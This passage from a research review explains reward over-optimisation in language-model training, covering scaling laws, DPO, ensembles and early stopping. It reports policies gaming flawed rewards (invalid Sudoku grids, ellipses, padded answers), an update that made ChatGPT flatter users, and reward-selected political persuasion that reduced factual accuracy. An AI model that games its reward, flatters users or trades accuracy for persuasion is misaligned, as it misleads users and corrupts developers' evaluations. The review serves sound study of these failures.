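The closest independent evidence comes from fiction. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four versions of OLMo 32B continue the openings of 3,353 human-written stories: the base model, then the versions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A classifier labelled the emotion in each sentence of the continuations. Conflict, surprise and curiosity became less common than in the human-written continuations, and neutral sentences more common. The gap was largest for stories from *The New Yorker*, where 41% of the human-written sentences expressed one of these stronger emotions.

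Li and colleagues found that each stage of training reduced variation further, including supervised fine-tuning, which normally has no KL penalty. The penalty is therefore unlikely to explain all of the flattening. The comparison between the base model and the supervised fine-tuned model is less controlled than the others because the base model received only the story's opening, while the later versions were also told to continue it.

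Results from studies of finished models are more mixed, and these studies don't isolate the effect of preference training. In *CLEAR* (2025), average polarity fell slightly, from 13.2% to 11.4%, when Llama 3.1 rewrote argumentative texts. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that the most common change in summaries of Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral, which affected 6–7% of summaries by Llama and GPT-3.5 models and 21% by Phi-3-mini. In summaries of news interviews, shifts from neutral to negative were almost as common as shifts from negative to neutral.

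In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The models increased the use of positive words by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%, while human revisions typically changed each emotion category by less than 5%.

In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and randomly gave some of them access to GPT-4o mini. Heavy users' essays were 69% more likely to take a neutral position than essays by people without access. But participants chose how much to use the model, so people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more. The two results also concern different properties, since an essay can use plenty of emotional words without taking a side.

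A neutral starting model can limit training even when the reward favours emotional text. In *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, Kim and Khalid (2026) used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B to write at a requested level of pleasantness from −1 to 1. Raising the requested level by 1 raised the measured level by only 0.26. The starting model had generated the texts for the preference pairs, and even the most extreme candidate for each prompt was, on average, only about 0.22 from neutral.

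Kim and Khalid then requested extreme levels more often during training and sampled more candidates at a higher temperature, which makes unusual text more likely. This raised the response from 0.26 to 0.40, and a similar setup with Qwen3 8B reached 0.44. Because they changed several things at once, the contribution of each is unclear, and they measured the results only with classifiers. But they kept DPO's β at 0.1 throughout, so the policy became more expressive without a weaker tie to the reference model.

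## Why does text get worse while its reward score keeps rising?

Choosing texts for their high scores favours those the reward model overrates. This alone makes the real gain smaller than the increase in score. Text gets worse when training also moves the policy away from the kind of text the reward model scored accurately, or when the reward leaves out something that matters.

Suppose a reward model's score for a hotel summary is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 summaries then has an average score of 3.55, half of it quality and half error. Gao and colleagues give the general rule. If a summary scores s above the average, its expected quality above the average is

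s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Under this rule, a higher score always goes with higher expected quality, so random error can explain disappointing gains but not a decline. Quality can decline only if the errors grow as the text changes. For example, a reward model might learn to reward length because longer answers were better in its training data, and keep rewarding it long after extra length has stopped helping.

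The score can also be an accurate measure of sentiment but a poor measure of text quality. The classifier correctly labelled the output positive even when the translation policy had reduced positive tweets to "I'm happy".

An imperfect reward doesn't always make text worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every text too high by the same amount. This proxy ranks texts exactly as the gold reward does, so selecting by it does no harm. Depending on the proxy's errors, the gold reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

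### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues used their 6-billion-parameter gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.

They then raised the proxy reward either with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, or with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged model and returns the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 nats for n = 100.

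Both methods first raised the gold reward and then lowered it. With d as the square root of the KL, these curves fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The constants α and β are fitted to the data, so this β is not the KL coefficient. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down.

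To find the peak of the reinforcement learning curve, set its derivative to zero:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1)

At its peak, R equals βd. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.48, which is a KL divergence of about 20.

| KL | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 6.32 | 1.66 |
| 148 | 12.18 | 0 |

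The curve is fairly flat near its peak. Stopping at half the ideal KL loses about 5% of the best gain, and stopping at twice the ideal loses about 7%. But the position of the peak depends heavily on β. Lowering β to 0.3 moves the peak to a KL of 106 and raises the peak gain to 3.09.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is probably inaccurate near the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

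Both curves are averages over many prompts, and the scores for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 samples was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000 samples, it was a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

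### Reward-model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger reward models delayed the decline. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was about the same for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as the size increased. In the formula, a smaller β makes the peak later and higher.

More preference data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons improved results, but repeating the same ones four times did not. A larger policy started with better answers and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

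These KL values don't transfer from one method to the other, because PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO reached a higher peak.

The researchers also tested several KL penalties. At the same KL, policies trained with a penalty had a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward. A strong penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, which had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds for the hotel summariser, the penalty would help only by stopping the policy before or near the gold reward's peak.

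### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO can over-optimise too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same preference pairs. They tried seven KL coefficients for each method, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

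As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates generally rose and then fell. Policies with a weak KL constraint often did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The reinforcement learning curve from 2022 fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d (the best-of-n curve plus a constant) fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate, but they don't establish its exact formula.

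DPO can go wrong because its loss depends only on the texts in the preference pairs. Suppose there are three possible summaries, A, B and C. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that writes A and B half the time each meets this condition, but so does one that almost always writes C and gives A and B the same small probability.

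Rafailov and colleagues confirmed this in a toy experiment with a small network and a single preference pair. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

### How much optimisation can the data support?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement that a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A share p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL, then

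gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The data term arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The policy has no information about other responses, so it can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N) above their mean, so it grows very slowly with N.

With 50,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the limit stops rising at a KL of 6.9 nats. Ten times as many comparisons move that point only to 9.2 nats. Beyond that point the limit stays flat, so a shortage of data can explain why further optimisation stops helping, but a decline has to come from the proxy's errors.

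Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward grew roughly as √(log M), with an R² between 0.947 and 0.992 across ten settings. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

They tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the best policy under a KL penalty, but didn't train a policy. They also used the gold reward to find the best n for each proxy, which a developer without a gold reward might miss.

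### Rare texts with enormous scores

A KL penalty fails in a different way if the reward has enormous errors on a few texts. A policy can then get a very high average reward by writing those texts slightly more often, while most of its output stays the same. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as the errors get larger.

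For example, suppose the reference model produces texts with an error above t with probability 1/t³. A policy that raises this probability to 1/t adds at least 1 to its average reward. The table gives the KL this requires for this heavy tail and for a light tail, where the original probability is e⁻ᵗ.

| Error threshold t | Share of such texts in the policy's output | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
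|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the required KL shrinks towards zero, so even a strict penalty wouldn't rule the policy out. In the last row, 99.99% of the policy's output is still the same kind of text as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart and prove that such policies exist, but actual training may not find them.

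Researchers tested two open reward models, whose scores appeared to have light tails, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. Generating the best one 1% of the time would have increased KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02.

In theory, if the proxy reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty enough can raise quality to any level. Such errors therefore can't explain why quality fell in the 2022 experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the errors there were probably related to quality, so the texts the proxy overrated most also tended to be bad.

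A polarity distance is always between 0 and 1, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed. This isn't guaranteed for a reward based on a classifier's raw logit, which is unbounded. Bounded rewards can still cause ordinary over-optimisation. The "I'm happy" translations, for example, came from a reward that was a probability.

### Reward-model ensembles

If several reward models make different mistakes, a text that fools one of them may not fool the others. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores into one reward: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. The gold reward was again a larger model, and in some runs they reversed 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement between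 people.

With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, using the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models prevented over-optimisation, as did penalising disagreement between the models. Averaging their scores did not prevent it when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 75% compared with a single reward model.

PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rewards reduced over-optimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without making the final policy noticeably worse. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which made the final policy considerably worse.

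Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic after testing ensembles on human preference data. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. When they used best-of-n sampling to summarise Reddit posts, a larger reward model preferred the selected summaries to the starting policy's at these rates:

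| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Pretraining the ensemble's members differently made their errors more varied, but they still shared some. For example, they all gave higher scores to much longer Reddit summaries, so the policy trained on the ensemble learned to write them. The amount of over-optimisation detected also depended on the judge. PaLM 2, which had not seen the preference data, detected more than the larger reward model, which had trained on the same data as the ensemble.

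Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors reduce the benefit. If J reward models have errors of equal size with an average correlation ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent models:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

If the errors of reward models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces error variance only as much as averaging 1.67 independent ones, and averaging a hundred only as much as 1.98. Disagreement between the models can't reveal the errors they share. If every model overrates a stock phrase by 0.3, their scores are the same as if the phrase really were 0.3 better. Detecting the error takes outside evidence, such as human ratings.

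Running several reward models also takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three separate output layers. That model reached gold rewards similar to those of three full models, with one pass through the training data rather than their three.

### Early stopping and fresh labels

Early stopping means keeping the policy from before the gold reward falls. The proxy reward can't be used to find that point, because it keeps rising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a language model to answer medical questions, using a reward based on written grading criteria. The model's gold score on a separate medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower after 600 steps, while the proxy rose to 72%.

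Other readily available measurements may not help. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, DPO's accuracy at predicting preferences had little or no relation to the quality of the policy's summaries. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a method that uses the reward model's internal representations to estimate where its scores are unreliable, but the survey notes that less optimisation doesn't repair an unreliable reward.

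A few gold ratings may be enough to choose a stopping point. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) proposes using a small gold-scored sample to decide how strongly the reward should influence the output. The constrained training described earlier also needed the gold reward to find its targets.

Stopping limits the damage but leaves the reward model as it was. The alternative is to collect new labels on the policy's latest output, retrain the reward model and continue. If the fitted constants stay the same and each of k rounds covers an equal share of the total distance d, Gao and colleagues' curve predicts an extra gain of

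β · d · log k

In the example with a peak gain of 1.79, splitting the same distance into four rounds would raise the gain to 4.28. Each extra round adds less than the one before. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, while going from three to four adds 0.29βd.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a small Pythia policy and a larger reward model supplying the labels. Over-optimisation decreased but did not disappear, and for most methods the improvements shrank after three rounds. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest labels.

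They also compared ways of starting each round. Continuing from the latest policy often failed to undo earlier over-optimisation. Restarting from the original supervised model was more robust but limited how far the policy could improve. The formula assumes that distance accumulates across rounds, so it doesn't describe runs that restart from the original model.

### Sentiment and stance rewards

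These experiments measured the quality of summaries or answers to general instructions, so the travel site can't use their fitted constants to decide when to stop training on a polarity reward. The sentiment studies by Lei, Tebbifakhr, Kumari and their colleagues compared finished systems or tracked automatic scores during training, but none plotted human ratings against KL.

The usual remedies may also help less when the reward measures only one property. Ensembles of reward models helped relatively little when Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy only for factual consistency. They suggest that all the reward models gave high scores to the same easy strategy of writing very short summaries. Stock phrases could cause the same problem for sentiment, because all good classifiers would correctly label "I'm happy" as positive. New sentiment labels would also be positive, so the remedy has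 to be a reward for content.

New human labels should be more useful when the classifier is wrong. A stance classifier that has learned to recognise news outlets by their style may misjudge generated summaries, and other classifiers trained on the same articles could share the fault. Retraining the classifier on human stance labels for the policy's own summaries could correct this.

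## Which flaws of a reward model show up in the text?

A reward model can score above 99% on its test data, and a policy trained with it can still write mostly bad text. The cases the reward model misjudges may be rare in the test data, but the policy can produce them every time. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, describe three causes: wrong labels, patterns that happen to accompany good labels, and text unlike anything the reward model trained on.

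They tested each cause with Sudoku grids, because a simple program can check whether a grid is valid. The policy received the first 36 to 80 of a completed grid's 81 numbers, written out row by row, and had to generate the rest. Its reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the grid was valid.

### Wrong labels

The first dataset contained a million grids, half of them labelled valid. Pang and colleagues deliberately labelled 500 invalid grids "valid", and these were the only ones in the dataset that ended in 7. This imitates labellers who make the same mistake about every text of a certain kind, such as marking a hotel review as positive whenever it mentions a free upgrade.

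The classifier was right about 99.3% of the test grids, but it accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids that ended in 7. The test couldn't have revealed this, because its grids came from the same mislabelled collection. About 25 of the 50,000 test grids would have been invalid grids ending in 7, and the test counted "valid" as the right answer for them.

During reinforcement learning the average reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of the grids were valid, and about 85% ended in 7. A reward that high suggests that over 80% are valid. A model trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the 500 bad ones, completed 74.7% of its grids correctly. Only one in a thousand of the grids it imitated ended in 7, so reinforcement learning made this pattern about 850 times as common as it was in the data.

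### Patterns that accompany good labels

A reward model can learn a bad rule even if every label is correct. The second dataset had 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones, all correctly labelled. In 99.9% of the invalid grids, the last nine numbers included a repeat, which never happens in a valid grid. The classifier could therefore classify almost every grid correctly by checking only those nine numbers, and it scored 99.9% on its test.

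In the first 1,500 training steps, the policy wrote about 133,000 grids whose last nine numbers had no repeats, and 92.8% of them were invalid. The invalid grids earned an average reward of 0.983 and the valid ones 0.999, so getting the rest of the grid right added little reward.

Pang and colleagues found the same problem in translation from Chinese to English. Experts had marked the errors in a set of translations, and a model learned to predict which tokens were free of errors. The policy then received a reward for each token based on these predictions. The experts had found no error in 98.3% of the ellipses ("..."), and during training the share of translations containing one rose above three-quarters. BLEU, which was not part of the reward, was 23.1 before reinforcement learning and never exceeded 21.0 afterwards.

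In another run, the policy overused the word "conduct". A sentence about 66 countries that had reported evidence of Zika transmission became one in which they "have been able to conduct the evidence". In a further run, "in accordance with" became common. Banning one overused word may therefore just cause the policy to overuse another, and Pang and colleagues suspect that some of the replacements would be harder to spot.

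The choice of labellers can create such patterns too. Pang and colleagues cite a finding that training on human feedback may amplify one-sided political views, possibly because the labellers were unrepresentative. A stance reward built from the judgements of people who mostly share one political view could have the same effect.

### Text unlike the training data

In the third dataset, every grid ended in 1. The classifier scored 96.5% on its test. It accepted only one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in another number. The policy's reward again rose above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

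Summaries can differ from the reward model's training data just by being very short. Pang and colleagues trained a summariser to write statements faithful to every article in a group. The classifier that supplied the reward was 79% accurate, but its training data contained no summary shorter than seven tokens. After reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the summaries had at most two tokens. Summaries this short can hardly contradict an article, but they are useless to a reader.

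BLEURT, a model trained on human ratings of translation quality, showed a similar gap when used as the reward for German-to-English translation. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in its training data repeated more than 40% of their three-word sequences. For long source sentences, translations with that much repetition scored an average of 42.7 during early training, while those with less than 20% repetition scored 42.3. The policy's overall BLEURT score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but a simple count of repeated sequences showed that its long translations became more repetitive, even under a stronger KL penalty.

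These experiments show that reward gaming can happen, but they don't measure how often it does. The Sudoku policies had only 43,000 parameters, and Pang and colleagues chose the KL coefficient that gave the highest reward on validation data, which favours policies that exploit the reward.

The three causes also differ in how well a second classifier can expose them. A second classifier trained on the same mislabelled grids would probably also accept grids ending in 7. In the third case, the classifiers had no data to judge by, so they might disagree. If each wrongly accepted 65.9% of the unfamiliar grids and their errors were independent, both would accept 43%. The second classifier would then catch about a third of the grids that fooled the first, and the same limit applies to ensembles.

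### Longer answers

Padding is harder to notice than repetition because each sentence may read well. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 7B with PPO on three preference datasets, covering general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and conversations (RLCD). Outputs became longer in all three cases.

To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length, they sorted the outputs into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each group before and after training. They also trained policies with a reward that ignored everything except length:

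R = 1 − |length/L − 1|

L is a fixed target, so this has the same form as a reward for hitting a target polarity. OpenAI models judged how often each policy's answers beat the supervised model's.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length groups | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
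| Win rate with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Reward model's test accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, almost all the gain in reward came from longer answers. The length reward did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because the judges also prefer long answers. But the longest of eight answers from the supervised model won only 48%, 57% and 52% of comparisons, even though on WebGPT and RLCD these answers were longer than those of the policies trained for length.

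The KL penalty may explain the difference. Without it, the length reward's win rates were 53%, 58% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully. A longer answer can be more informative, so length is not always a fault.

Removing the length bias from the WebGPT preference data cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. Data augmentation worked better, with a correlation of 0.35 and an accuracy of 62.5%. The researchers also tried changes to PPO, such as penalising length and raising the KL coefficient. When training still worked, these changes usually limited the growth in output length, but the outputs were still longer than the supervised model's and earned less reward than with standard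 PPO.

### Overused words

Readers often associate words such as "delve" and "underscore" with AI-written text. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause in Llama 3.2 3B. They gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to the base model and to the Instruct version, which was further trained with supervised instruction tuning and DPO, and counted the words in the continuations.

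"Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, and the verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more than the base model did. It also used 813 of those words more than the human authors did in the second halves of their abstracts.

The counts can't separate the effect of DPO from that of instruction tuning, so Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer these words. They had the Instruct model write many versions of the same abstracts and chose 30 pairs in which one version used the words much more than the other. They left out versions containing "delve" and other notorious examples. They recruited participants, mostly in Africa, in countries like those where AI companies often hire labellers. Participants chose the version with more of the remaining words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings.

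Even this slight preference could have a large effect. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. The formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of the preferred version by 2.6 at β = 0.1 and by about 120 at β = 0.02.

But the evidence for the preference is weaker than the paper suggests. The main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it tests whether the average is above zero rather than above 50%, the level expected by chance. Its figures imply a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above chance.

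Raters chose the version with more of these words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward had seen a similar dislike of "delve" in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), a study with 201 people recruited in India. They suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to raters.

### Stories that end in a wedding

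A sentiment reward can also favour one topic. The main example is an anecdote from Paul Christiano about his time at OpenAI, retold in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong. Researchers there accidentally over-optimised a GPT policy for positive sentiment, and its stories ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. Usually the transition made sense, but at least once the policy inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

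The prompts came from fiction, as they did when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on passages from BookCorpus, but the post doesn't identify the policy. It also describes its retelling as only approximate, and as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not investigate further. The anecdote is therefore weak evidence, though one would expect this behaviour from a reward that doesn't depend on the prompt.

Suppose a classifier scores weddings at 0.99 and other happy endings at 0.97. At β = 0.005, the best policy multiplies the odds of a wedding over another happy ending by about 55, however the story began. A reward for matching the input's polarity would not push a sad story towards a wedding, but it could still favour a particular topic at each level of sentiment.

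### More persuasive, less accurate

A reward can also work as intended and still damage something it doesn't measure. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. In most conditions, participants rated their agreement with a set position before and after talking with a model that argued for it.

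The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations as a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change. With 12 candidates, this best-of-n sampling gives a KL divergence of only about 1.6 nats per reply.

On Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, choosing replies with the reward model increased the change in opinion by 2.3 percentage points on average. With the smaller model, the change rose from about 6 points to 9. Supervised training on 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. For models that developers had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the reward model added about 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies may have been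 too similar for the choice to matter much.

The Llama models also made an average of 1.15 more factual claims per conversation when the reward model chose their replies. The researchers counted and checked claims using GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers, whose counts correlated at 0.87. They report that where their training and prompting methods made models more persuasive, they also systematically reduced factual accuracy.

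The text did become more persuasive, as measured by participants' own ratings rather than the reward model's predictions. But the reward had no term for accuracy, so a false claim scored as well as a true one if it was equally convincing. Checking the text with a second model of persuasiveness, however accurate, would not have revealed this problem.

### Flattery in ChatGPT

A new reward can cause trouble by weakening the influence of an existing one. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

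Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the main reward but 0.5 higher on predicted user approval. In a weighted sum where the main reward has a weight of 1, the flattering reply gets the higher total once approval has a weight above 0.4, even though the main reward still penalises flattery by the same amount.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results from training without the new reward. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

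The tests before launch looked good as well. OpenAI had no automatic evaluation specifically for flattery, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Their approval was poor evidence, because the company had just added a reward based on the same kind of approval. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the launch, and later said it would add tests for flattery and give more weight to hands-on testing.

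### How goblins spread

A less harmful habit, mentioning goblins and gremlins, was easier to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Much of the increase involved an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in all other responses.

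The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explained some of the mentions of goblins. To check whether training had also contributed, OpenAI compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training creature words also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. This is a concern for any style reward, because a policy trained to write cheerful hotel summaries might also become more cheerful when writing about a fire.

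The habit also spread through training data. Developers often use a model's outputs as examples for later supervised training, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's supervised data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as overused, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A word count can flag all of these words, but someone has to read the text to tell odd metaphors from legitimate uses.

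OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI instructed its coding agent, Codex, to suppress mentions of the creatures.

### Which faults come from supervised training?

A strange pattern in a finished model's text doesn't show that a reward caused it. *Mysteries of mode collapse* originally attributed the stock answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 to reinforcement learning. When asked whether bugs are real, for example, the model almost always replied that there was no one answer. A correction to the post says that, according to credible sources, this model was not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI had used the same feedback data with a slightly different method, so the stock answers could still have come from people's preferences.

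*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a 2023 reply, finds no strong argument that reinforcement learning from human feedback should reduce variety more than other fine-tuning does, but accepts that over-optimised policies produce less varied text.

Supervised training can produce other faults on this list. Pang and colleagues note that models trained only to imitate human text often give high probability to repetitive or overly short outputs. A KL penalty that keeps the policy near such a model may preserve these faults. Supervised fine-tuning also flattens emotion, so neutral summaries are hard to attribute to a reward.

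A better test is to compare the policy with the supervised model it started from, as Singhal and colleagues did for length. Hackenburg and colleagues further separated the effects of supervised persuasion training and the reward model by testing the Llama models with each, with both and with neither. Juzek and Ward's comparison of Base with Instruct is less informative because the two versions differ by several kinds of training.

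Even a clean comparison of a model before and after reinforcement learning can fail to reveal the original cause of a flaw. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Goblins were already in its supervised data, partly because of a reward used to train an earlier model. Developers making the comparison could therefore have blamed supervised training. To find the earlier reward, they would have to trace which model wrote the training examples and which rewards had shaped that model.
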